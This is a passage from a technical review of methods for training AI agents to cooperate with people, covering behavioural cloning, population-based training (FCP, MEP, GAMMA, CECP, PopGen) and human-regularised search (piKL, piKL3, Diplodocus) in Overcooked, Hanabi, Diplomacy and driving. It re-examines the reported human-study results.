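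Knott and colleagues then tried three ways to improve on practice with a single clone. The first was to use 20 clones and draw one at random for each game. This raised scores on the tests and the average reward with a separate set of 20 simulated partners, even though the single clone used for comparison was the best of the 20. The size of the gain is a little surprising, because the clones all learned from the same records and differed only in their random starting points. One likely reason is that relying on one clone's quirk no longer helps when the other 19 lack it. Mistakes that all 20 share because the records never covered some situation would remain. The researchers wanted to fit one clone to each person but couldn't collect enough play from anyone.

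The second was to start each training game from a state taken from a human game, so that the agent often encountered kitchens with dishes and onions lying about. This made agents more robust in nearly every comparison. But the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with the hand-written planners, so a designer who looked only at reward would have rejected the change.

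The third was to replace the clones with the hand-written planners, which behave sensibly everywhere. Practising with one planner instead of one clone improved the results in unusual states, but that benefit disappeared once training started from human states. Groups of planners didn't help and often made the results worse. This surprised Knott and colleagues, who suspect that the planners differed too much for the agent to learn to handle them all. A mixed group of ten clones and ten planners did about as well on the tests as 20 clones and earned more reward. The extra reward is hard to interpret, because the partners used to measure it were also half clones and half planners.

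Knott and colleagues dropped from their tests any situation where the right move depended on what the partner preferred. If the partner is empty-handed, for instance, it may be equally sensible for the agent to fetch an onion or a dish. Those are the cases where knowing people's habits matters most. So a high score would show that an agent copes with a messy kitchen or a stubborn partner, but would show little about whether it shares people's conventions.

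### Improving the training without improving the clone

More recent work has also tried to get more out of the clones that already exist. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, a paper they revised in 2025, train agents with the 2019 clones in three Overcooked kitchens and change the reward. At each step the agent receives

$$r=\kappa_E\,r_E+\kappa_A\,r_A+\kappa_H\,r_H$$

where *r<sub>E</sub>* is the ordinary reward from the game, *r<sub>A</sub>* encourages the agent to try unusual actions, and *r<sub>H</sub>* uses the clone to consider what the human might have done instead. The weights κ change over the course of training, so that exploration counts for more early on and soups count for more later.

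The bonus for unusual actions is proportional to −log π(*a* | *o*), where *o* is what the agent observes. An action that the agent takes 70% of the time earns 0.36, and one that it takes 10% of the time earns 2.30. When each bonus is weighted by how often the agent earns it, the average is exactly the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The method therefore differs less from the usual entropy bonus than Hao and colleagues' contrast between the two suggests. Whatever is new in the method lies more in the human term and the changing weights.

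In simulation, the method earned about 20% more reward than the best earlier methods and used its training data about 38% more efficiently. Hao and colleagues argue that it works with any model of the human, as long as the partner behaves the same way in training and in use. They support this with a second game, where a simple random partner stands in for the human. But real people are likely to break that condition. In terms of the bound, a better search reduces ε, which is how far training falls short of the best response to the clone. It does not change δ, and a more thorough search may also be better at finding the clone's mistakes.

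Testing with a different clone gives some protection, because an agent that has learned to exploit the quirks of one clone should lose points with another. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, still using the 2019 recordings, fit one clone to 70% of the games in each kitchen and a second to the remaining 30%, and used the second only for evaluation. But the second clone learns from only five recorded games in most kitchens and three in Forced Coordination. Both clones also have the same design and learn from the same pool of players, so an agent can pass the test by exploiting a mistake they share.

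## Training an agent against a varied population of partners

A best response to a clone relies on the clone's mistakes as well as its insights, and most clones learn from very few human games. Population-based methods instead train one agent with many simulated partners, in the hope that a person will resemble some of them. Given a set of partners *P*, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{b\in P} J(\pi,b)$$

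The result depends on what *P* contains, and the earliest populations contained little variety.

### Why agents that train together end up alike

Suppose 100 cooks meet in random pairs in a corridor and keep left 55% of the time on average. A cook who always keeps left will get past in 55% of meetings, and one who always keeps right will get past in 45%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes every cook towards keeping left, which makes keeping left succeed even more often. By the end of training, all 100 cooks keep left. An agent that has practised with the whole group is no better prepared for someone who keeps right than an agent that practised only with itself.

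Strouse and colleagues call this arrangement population play. It had already produced agents that could cooperate with people in competitive team games, but when every player shares one reward, it encourages them all to play the same way. The population-based training that Carroll and colleagues used in 2019 allowed even less variety, because it involved only three agents and kept replacing the worst with a copy of the best. A larger population does make some difference, as population play with 32 agents did significantly better than self-play in Strouse and colleagues' experiments.

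### Fictitious Co-Play

In Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Strouse and colleagues first train 32 partner agents, each only with copies of itself. The agents differ only in the random starting weights of their networks. In the corridor, each would settle on one side by chance, and the probability that all 32 chose the same side would be about one in two billion.

The team then saves three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained one. This gives 96 partners from only 32 training runs, since each run also produces the earlier versions. Finally, the team freezes all 96, as BR-BC does with its clone, and trains a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in each game.

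An agent often needs memory to respond best to a mixed population of partners, though it needs none with a single memoryless clone. Suppose half the partners always keep left and half always keep right, and the agent meets the same partner ten times in a row. Without memory, it will get past 5 times on average. If it remembers the first encounter, the average rises to 9.5, because it has to guess only once. The FCP agent's network has a memory, so training can reward it for working out what kind of partner it has.

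Different random starting weights lead to different habits only if self-play can easily settle on more than one habit. In the Stag Hunt that Lerer and Peysakhovich studied, agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt. A population of 32 such agents would contain no hunters, and a best response to it would be unprepared for a partner who hunts.

The earlier versions turned out to matter a great deal. Strouse and colleagues removed them and trained the agent with only the 32 experts. They also tried replacing the missing variety in skill with variety in the partners' networks, some of which had memory or more units than others. The table gives average deliveries in games of 540 steps, across all five kitchens:

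| Partner in the test | All three versions | Experts only | Experts with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The number of self-play agents had a smaller effect. With 4 agents in three versions each, FCP delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, and going from 32 agents to 128 raised deliveries only from 10.6 to 10.8. So 12 partners of mixed skill prepared the agent better than 32 experts did. In these kitchens, practicing with weak players seems to have helped more than practicing with a wide range of conventions. A partner that does nothing useful forces the agent to learn the whole job, which prepares it for people who stand still much of the time.

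### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, with agents trained by the different methods, in random order. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus of $6.74 works out to about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

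Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with BR-BC (t(1707) = 7.8), population play (t = 8.2) or self-play (t = 12.3), p < .001 for each. FCP did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. Removing the earlier versions from its training significantly reduced deliveries with people too.

BR-BC also beat self-play (t = 4.5, p < .001). This strengthens the corresponding 2019 result, which had depended on excluding some games.

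Participants' preferences were less decisive than the scores. They preferred FCP to self-play (p < .001), population play (p = .011) and BR-BC (p = .047). If these p-values are uncorrected, a standard correction for the four comparisons with FCP would lower the significance threshold to .0125, and the preference over BR-BC would no longer be significant. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents to FCP. Participants also preferred BR-BC to population play (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries, so an agent can be more pleasant to work with without being more productive.

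Strouse and colleagues looked at how the players behaved to find out why FCP did well. The FCP agent moved on about 35% of steps, more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. They read this as a sign that the agent got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to go around, while others stayed stuck until the participant moved. Movement is indirect evidence, though, because an agent that wanders uselessly also moves a lot.

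Strouse and colleagues also compared how often players used each pot in kitchens with two. On a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used), people scored 0.14 and FCP 0.11, while all the other agents strongly favoured one pot. The researchers consider a fixed preference a poor fit for people, who use both. It can be a poor fit if the agent ignores soup in the other pot, but in the example where two cooks must use different pots, the best response to a person who uses both is to stick to one. The comparison shows that FCP behaves more like people than the other agents do, but not that this is why its teams scored more.

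### How much the win over BR-BC shows

The clones in this study learned from very little play. Strouse and colleagues recorded five 1,200-step games between people in each kitchen. They used half the data to train BR-BC's practice partner and the other half to train the human proxy.

Five games contain 12,000 steps if each player's actions are counted separately, and each clone received half of them, or about 6,000 per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues compare 12,000 steps with 18,000 in 2019, but the 12,000 appears to be the total before they split the data, while the 18,000 is what each 2019 clone received after the split. Counted the same way, the new clones had about a third as much data.

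FCP may have beaten an agent that had practised with an unusually poor model of people. Strouse and colleagues noticed no difference in performance between their clones and the 2019 clones, and theirs did better in three kitchens and worse in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. But a clone's score is a weak guide to how closely it resembles people, which is what matters in a practice partner.

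The comparison also changes both the number of practice partners and whether they were based on human play. BR-BC practised with one partner based on human play, while FCP practised with 96 partners made without human data. Knott and colleagues had already found that 20 clones fitted to the same records made better practice partners than one, at least in tests without people. Training a best response to many clones would have shown whether FCP won because its partners were synthetic or because it had more of them. Strouse and colleagues cite Knott and colleagues' result and suggest testing such an agent with people.

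FCP's win shows that an agent trained without any human data can work well with people in these kitchens. The method takes a lot of computation, since each of the 32 partners trains for a billion steps. No participant played with a clone, so the study provides no evidence about how well imitation agents work with people.

### Rewarding agents for being different

FCP leaves variety to chance. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward it directly. Their method, MEP, first averages the action probabilities of all *n* agents in a given state:

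$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Each agent then trains with a copy of itself and receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus of −α log π̄(*a* | *s*) for each action, where α scales the bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that are rare across the population.

In a population of two cooks who both always keep left in the corridor, the average probability of left is 1 and the bonus is zero. If one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, each direction has an average probability of one half and every move earns a bonus of 0.69α. Two cooks who choose at random would earn the same bonus, so the formula alone does not distinguish varied habits from a lack of habits. Cooks with fixed habits earn more of the ordinary reward, though, because a random cook collides with its own copy half the time.

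The bonus does not guarantee that the agents all differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues later compared the action probabilities of eight MEP agents in each kitchen. On average, these agents differed from one another more than FCP's agents did, but two of the MEP agents in Forced Coordination were almost identical.

MEP also changes how often the new agent trains with each partner. An agent that maximises its average score can neglect difficult partners. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank partners from easiest to hardest and choose each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank. With five agents in three versions each, the hardest of the 15 partners appears in 23% of games, compared with 7% if all were equally likely.

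They support this with a guarantee. Suppose the agent scores at least *C* with every partner in its population, and one of those partners has action probabilities within a fraction ε of the person's in every situation. Then, in a game of *T* steps, the agent's score with the person is at least

$$C(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

With a 1% difference and 400 steps, the guaranteed score is less than 2% of *C*. The actual score could be far higher, but covering human play in this strict sense would require a partner that matches the person almost exactly.

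Zhao and colleagues tested MEP with workers on Mechanical Turk. Averaged over the five kitchens, MEP scored higher than FCP and an earlier diversity method, and about as high as pairs of people. Their version of FCP used 10 self-play agents, not the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used. For self-play and population-based training, Zhao and colleagues reused the human results from the 2019 experiment. That experiment also tested BR-BC, but the comparisons they describe do not include it.

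### Giving partners their own preferences

FCP and MEP both train partners to maximize the game's reward, though FCP also keeps some partly trained versions. People may also care about things the score leaves out. Someone might prefer to carry dishes, or put onions on the counter just to be tidy. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) presents Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), a method that builds partners with such motives.

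HSP trains two players together. The first earns the game's true reward *R*<sub>t</sub>, and the second earns a hidden reward *R*<sub>w</sub>. They aim for an equilibrium (*a*, *w*) in which neither can gain by changing policy:

$$J(a,w\mid R_t)\ge J(a',w\mid R_t)\qquad J(a,w\mid R_w)\ge J(a,w'\mid R_w)$$

for every alternative *a′* and *w′*. Each choice of *R*<sub>w</sub> can give a different partner. In the corridor, for example, a hidden reward of 2 points for keeping right would make the partner keep right even at the cost of a collision, and the first player would have to learn to keep right too.

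The paper proves that for any human policy that is consistent and does not adapt, some hidden reward can produce it. The proof does not cover the person in the ten-round pot game, who changes their habit after watching the AI. The designer also has to decide which hidden rewards to sample. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, class this kind of reward design as a method that uses knowledge of the particular game.

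### Generating new partners from old ones

A finite population can miss combinations of habits even if it contains each habit separately. Liang and colleagues address this with GAMMA, which trains a network to generate partners. The training data can be games between simulated agents, games between people, or both.

GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises the player's style as a vector *z* of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from *z* and from that player's situations and actions so far. In essence, the two parts together learn to maximise

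$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

where τ is the recorded game. The first term is the usual cloning objective with *z* added. The second keeps the distribution of styles close to a standard bell curve, so that a designer can draw a random *z* and get a plausible player. An ordinary clone would blend the styles into one.

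For each practice game, GAMMA draws a new *z* and uses the decoder as the partner. The agent trains only to maximize reward. If a few human games are available, a variant called human-adaptive GAMMA encodes them, centres the random draws on their average *z*, and adjusts the decoder to fit them better. This variant still learns mostly from simulated play, which is unlimited, and uses the human data to determine which part of it to concentrate on.

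The partners GAMMA generates depend on the population it learns from. Liang and colleagues designed a kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup but can spoil a dish by adding the wrong ingredient. They trained GAMMA on a population from CoMeDi, a method that searches for partners with incompatible conventions. No agent in that population had learned to use tomatoes, and the partners GAMMA generated from it didn't use them either.

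### A second comparison with clone-trained agents

Liang and colleagues put nine agents in front of 80 people, again recruited through Prolific, in Counter Circuit and the new kitchen. The average team scores were:

| Agent | Uses human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| FCP with GAMMA | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
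| CoMeDi with GAMMA | No | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| MEP with GAMMA | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| BR-BC | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| BR-BC with GAMMA | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adaptive GAMMA | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

BR-BC scored at least twice as much as FCP in both kitchens, reversing the result from 2021. It scored below MEP in Counter Circuit and above it in Multi-strategy Counter. BR-BC was also far ahead of FCP in an earlier set of human scores, which the paper prints but labels outdated.

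This time, BR-BC drew on more human play. The data for Counter Circuit were the 15 recordings from 2019. For the new kitchen, Liang and colleagues collected 38 games of about 400 steps, although their appendices disagree about how many they used for training. Either dataset is at least two and a half times the size of the one Strouse and colleagues had for each kitchen, before any division between clones. The reversal is what one would expect if a shortage of data had held BR-BC back in 2021.

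FCP, however, was now at a disadvantage because it had 8 self-play agents instead of 32. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a human proxy, that change lowered deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1, far less than the gap here. Training length may have mattered more. Agents with simulated partners trained for 100 million steps and agents that used human data trained for 150 million, while the 2021 agents trained for a billion. The two studies also used different networks and learning algorithms. So neither ranking shows how well training with a clone works in general, and MEP's results suggest that this depends on the kitchen.

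Human data plausibly matters more in the complicated kitchen because a self-play population is less likely to include the combinations of habits people use there. If partners can differ in ten independent habits, each with two options, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and 8 or even 32 self-play agents will miss nearly all of them. People may use only a few, which a modest number of recordings could reveal. Strouse and colleagues warned that FCP might need an unrealistically large population in more complex games.

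Human-adaptive GAMMA had the highest score in both kitchens, but its lead over BR-BC in Multi-strategy Counter was not significant (p = .43). Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest baselines by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table work out to about 20% and 9%. None of the nine agents was a plain clone, so this experiment does not show how well people would do with an imitation agent either.

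### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

All these methods can vary the agent's partners while leaving it in one kitchen or a small set of them. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) instead varies the kitchen, training a single agent by self-play across automatically generated layouts, of which about 10<sup>17</sup> are possible. A habit that depends on one layout, such as always using the top pot, helps little when the next kitchen has its pots elsewhere. In tests with people, the agent scored higher than population-based training, and participants rated it above the leading earlier methods.

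But some conventions work in every kitchen. Two copies that always pass on the left will get past each other wherever the corridor is. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of failure in a simple foraging game with two goals, where two players score only if they go to the same one. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts coped well when the goals moved but did worse with an unfamiliar partner.

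Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both the partners and the layouts in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They train several agents by self-play across generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then train a new agent with six of these agents and their earlier versions, again across many kitchens. In the foraging game, when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, an agent trained with varied layouts but not varied partners earned about half as much reward as the CECP agent.

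CECP's network also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own next action. Because the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the network cannot predict it well without some representation of the partner. Removing this extra task lowered scores when separately trained agents played together.

In a study of 73 people, each participant played one game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than the other agents, even though most of them had trained in these kitchens and it had not. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The six agents included FCP, MEP and CoMeDi but none that had trained with a clone, so the study doesn't show where BR-BC would rank among them.

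CECP's partners were no more varied than those of its rivals on Zhang and colleagues' measure of how much agents' action probabilities differ. Its population averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Training across kitchens could explain CECP's better result, but the figures also suggest that differences in individual moves are a poor predictor of how useful a set of partners will be.

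### Working out what kind of partner this is

An agent trained with many kinds of partner still has to recognise which kind it is facing. To help with this, Liang and colleagues gave the agent GAMMA's style vector *z* for its current partner. In the new kitchen, the agent learned faster and reached a higher peak, but its performance then declined, apparently because it relied too heavily on the encoder, and they left the idea for future work. PACE, a method from 2024, gives the agent an extra reward for identifying its partner. It was among the agents that scored below CECP in the study with 73 people.

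CECP has no explicit label for its partner, but Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal state encodes information about the partner. They trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the simulated partner was an early, middle or late version. It did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. In games with people, the same classifier's labels loosely tracked experience, with the players it labelled as late versions reporting that they had played Overcooked the most.

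The agent's behaviour also changed with its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the top pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, apparently counting on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to go to the top pot, where its onion is enough to start the soup. Zhang and colleagues caution that the network represents general skill, not the finer intentions of a particular partner.

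Such inference may matter more in harder games. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing zero-shot coordination, in which players must work together without having played together before. Its version includes several ingredients, changing recipes and a limited field of view, so a player may have to infer from a partner's actions what the partner can see. None of the human studies of FCP, MEP, GAMMA or CECP used this version.

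### Partners written as programs

In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) distinguish varied strategies from varied movements. Two chefs who only carry onions follow the same strategy even if they take different routes, but a measure based on their actions would count them as different. The researchers' method, PopGen, defines variety in words instead.

A large language model generates many strategies from a description of the game, such as a chef who specialises in taking onions to pots. It generates more than the designer needs, then selects the best and turns each into a Python program that plays the game. Another model checks the program's games against the strategy description, and the language model revises the code until enough games pass or it runs out of attempts. The final agent trains with these programs and is paired more often with the difficult ones, as in MEP.

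Teiletche and colleagues also tried having the language model write a reward for each type of partner and training the partner on it, which is similar to HSP. The programs followed their descriptions more faithfully than these trained partners did and were better practice partners. This fits a known weakness of rewards, which is that an agent may learn to earn them without behaving as the designer meant.

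In four games, including Overcooked, the agent trained with PopGen's partners scored higher on average than agents trained with self-play, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. With the least compatible partner in Overcooked, it averaged 31 points, compared with 11 for CoMeDi, 2 for MEP and zero for self-play and FCP, but its score varied widely across its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 45. PopGen's agent also divided its work more evenly among four kitchen jobs. Averaged over the scripted partners, each job made up 21% to 27% of the jobs it completed, while the self-play and FCP agents put almost no onions in pots.

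The partners in these tests were hand-scripted programs rather than people, and none of the four rivals had learned from human data. PopGen selects behaviours partly for realism, but a language model judges whether a real player might plausibly play that way. Scripted partners with clearly defined roles may also suit an agent that trained with similar programs, whereas a person is likely to change roles halfway through a game.

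## Reinforcement learning held close to human play

A best response to a clone exploits the clone's mistakes, and most population-based methods avoid this by using no human data. Human-regularised reinforcement learning keeps the clone and uses it in a fourth way, as an anchor. Training still rewards the agent for a high score but penalises it for departing from what the clone would do.

### The piKL rule

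Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It measures departure from the clone by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. In each situation, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{BC}(a)}$$

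where *Q*(*a*) is the estimated score after action *a*, π<sub>BC</sub> is the clone and λ is the price of departing from it. The solution is

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{BC}(a)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The agent starts from the clone's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that rises exponentially with the score.

In the example of the two cooks who must use different pots, the person goes left 70% of the time, so the AI's *Q* values, which here are its chances of success, are 0.3 for going left and 0.7 for going right. A perfect clone of the person also goes left 70% of the time, so with λ = 0.4, the weight on left is 0.7 × exp(0.3/0.4) = 1.48 and the weight on right is 0.3 × exp(0.7/0.4) = 1.73. The AI therefore goes right 54% of the time.

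| λ | AI goes right | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain copying) | 30% | 42% |
| 1 | 39% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 68% |
| Close to 0 (best response) | 100% | 70% |

Here the anchor only hurts performance, because the *Q* values are correct and copying is the wrong thing to do. It helps when the *Q* values come from a faulty model. In an earlier example, the person went left 55% of the time but the clone did so only 45% of the time. The best response to that clone succeeded in 45% of rounds and the clone itself in 50.5%, while an anchored agent with λ = 0.1 would succeed in 48%. The anchor lowers the score somewhat when the model is right but limits the loss when it is wrong.

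When two actions lead to the same score, the rule also makes the agent choose them in the same proportions as people do, so it keeps human conventions that the score alone wouldn't select. An action that people strongly disfavor needs a clearly higher score to be chosen as often as the one they prefer. If people choose it 100 times less often, its score must be higher by λ × log 100, or about 4.6λ.

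Lerer and Peysakhovich's observationally augmented self-play had already added an imitation term to the training objective, but that term applied only to recorded situations. A clone assigns probabilities to actions in any situation, so it can also anchor the agent in unrecorded ones, though it is least reliable there.

### How strong the anchor should be

Jacob and colleagues tried the rule in two-player Hanabi, with a clone trained on about 236,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. To estimate *Q* for a move, their program guesses the player's hidden cards, plays the game to the end with the clone in both seats, and averages the final scores. It spreads 10,000 such playouts over the legal moves on every turn. In these results, two copies of the same agent play together and draw their moves at random from *P*:

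| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | About the same as the clone | 15.2 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

The clone alone and planning without an anchor both score lower than planning with a moderate anchor. The clone learned some bad moves from its data and sometimes samples an improbable one, which in Hanabi can reduce the team's score to zero. Without an anchor, each player plans as if its partner were the clone, when the partner is another planner. A moderate anchor keeps both planners close enough to the clone that this assumption is roughly correct.

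Many of the points lost with a strong anchor in this table are lost because the agents draw moves at random. When Jacob and colleagues had every agent take its most probable move instead, λ = 10 gave 22.0 points and λ = 0.5 gave 23.7. The clone alone rose from 8.8 to 19.7, above the 15.9 that people averaged in its training games. Taking the most common move filters out mistakes that only a few players make, so an imitator can outscore its demonstrators, although Carroll and colleagues considered this atypical. The comparison somewhat favors the clone, because two copies share every convention and two people matched on a website may not.

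Anchored search can predict human moves better than the clone does. In chess, it raised prediction accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 to 1999, and in Go from 57.8% to 58.5% for professionals. This is probably because strong players think ahead, while a clone picks a move without looking beyond the current position. If so, some of the search's departures from the clone bring it closer to human play.

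### The three stages of piKL3

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces piKL3, a Hanabi agent that uses the rule three times, each time to address a different weakness of the clone or of BR-BC.

The first stage produces a better model of people. A clone often plays worse than the average of the players it copies, so an agent that practises with it gets little experience of competent partners. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 new games in which each player followed the piKL rule, with λ sampled near 1, 2, 5 or 10. This took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. They then trained one network to copy those games, giving it the approximate λ as an extra input so that it can imitate several levels of skill. Paired with itself, the new model scores between 21.8 and 22.7 depending on λ, compared with 19.7 for the original clone. Even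 at its weakest setting, it scores well above the average of the human games, so it imitates good to very good players but not poor ones.

In the second stage, the agent trains as a best response to this model. Ordinary BR-BC exploits quirks of its simulated partner, so Hu and colleagues changed how the agent picks its next move during learning:

$$a'=\arg\max_a\left[Q(a)+\lambda\log\pi_{BC}(a)\right]$$

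With λ set to 0.1, a move that people make 100 times less often than another must be worth about half a point more, out of a maximum of 25, for the agent to prefer it. This discourages strange moves that gain very little but still lets the agent correct real mistakes.

The third stage runs during play with a person to guard against distribution shift. Before each move, the agent runs 5,000 playouts, assuming that the partner behaves like the human model from the first stage. The anchor is the agent from the second stage instead of the clone, and λ is 2, so a move that agent is 100 times less likely to play than its preferred one needs an advantage of about nine points to be chosen. Search rarely overrules that preference unless the preferred move risks a disaster, such as losing the last life.

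Hu and colleagues' comparison agent, BR-BC, had no anchor or search and averaged 23.2 points with the original clone. They suspect it overfitted because the clone is such a weak player. The score alone can't confirm this, since a best response should beat the clone's 19.7 even without exploiting the clone's habits, so games with people are a better test.

### piKL3 with strangers and with experts

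For their first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, Discord, social media and the Board Game Arena forum. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The order was random, all players had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Nobody could chat or practise together first. A game scored zero if the team lost all three lives.

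| Testers | Number | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its average score is 2.6 points higher, but the standard errors are 1.5 points for the human experts and 1.3 for piKL3. Treating the games as independent gives a p-value of about .18, so the claim is plausible but not established. Comparing the three games each tester played might be more precise.

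Two experts who had never met scored 23.1 together, well above any pairing with an AI, because the expert community has settled on a few published systems of conventions. Those conventions seem to be of little use with a beginner who has never heard of them. The agents learned from a wide range of players, few of whom were experts.

piKL3 and BR-BC did not differ significantly in this experiment. Hu and colleagues expected a difference to appear with strong partners, so in a second experiment they had experts play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point.

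| | BR-BC | piKL3 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.2 | 22.2 | .097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% | 31.9% | .058 |

Hu and colleagues call these results strongly suggestive. Neither p-value is below the usual threshold of .05, and both match what a one-sided test would give on the reported averages and standard errors. A two-sided test would give about .19 and .12. Each expert also played many games, so the games aren't fully independent.

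An advantage of one point may still matter, since points become harder to gain as the score approaches 25. But the evidence that the anchor improves on BR-BC with people is weak, and any improvement can't be attributed to a single stage because Hu and colleagues lacked the budget to test the stages separately. BR-BC itself did much better here than one might expect from Overcooked, probably largely because its clone had learned from 235,000 games instead of a few dozen. No tester played with a plain clone. Dizdarević and colleagues have since used the penalty for testing too, in the human proxies of their 2025 Hanabi benchmark.

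### Diplomacy, where cooperation is partial

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win, but players can use their units to support each other's, and it is very hard to win without such help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A high score can come from outplaying the others as well as from cooperating with them, so scores in Diplomacy are less direct evidence about teamwork than scores in Hanabi.

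Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus with a version of piKL in which the same clone anchors every player, but its strength (λ) can differ between the agent's own play and its model of everyone else. The methods described so far are then special cases:

| Strength of the anchor for the agent | Strength for the other players | Result |
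|---|---|---|
| Very strong | Any | Imitation agent |
| None | Very strong | Best response to a clone |
| None | None | Self-play |
| Weak | A range of strengths | Diplodocus |

Diplodocus models other players as staying close to human habits to varying degrees, while its own play is nearly free to maximize its score. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that this improves on a best response to a clone because people make fewer terrible moves than clones do, and because the agent has less opportunity to overfit to one partner.

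Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. An equal split of the points would give each player 14.3%.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot, a best response to a clone | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
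| DORA, self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Of the two versions of Diplodocus, "High" kept closer to human play during training. The self-play agent did much worse than the three agents that used human data. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The difference is clearer in their games among AI players, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Three human experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

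No imitation agent played in the tournament. In Jacob and colleagues' earlier games among AI players, an imitation agent averaged 7.9% in a mixed pool. An agent that planned while staying close to the imitation agent's play averaged 32.9%, and one that planned without that constraint averaged 31.3%, so most of the gain over copying came from planning.

### Driving among recorded drivers

Drivers have their own destinations but share an interest in avoiding collisions, and they rely heavily on convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained agents by self-play with a small penalty for departing from that policy. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise, so the agents could learn driving conventions only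 through the penalty or because the conventions helped them arrive.

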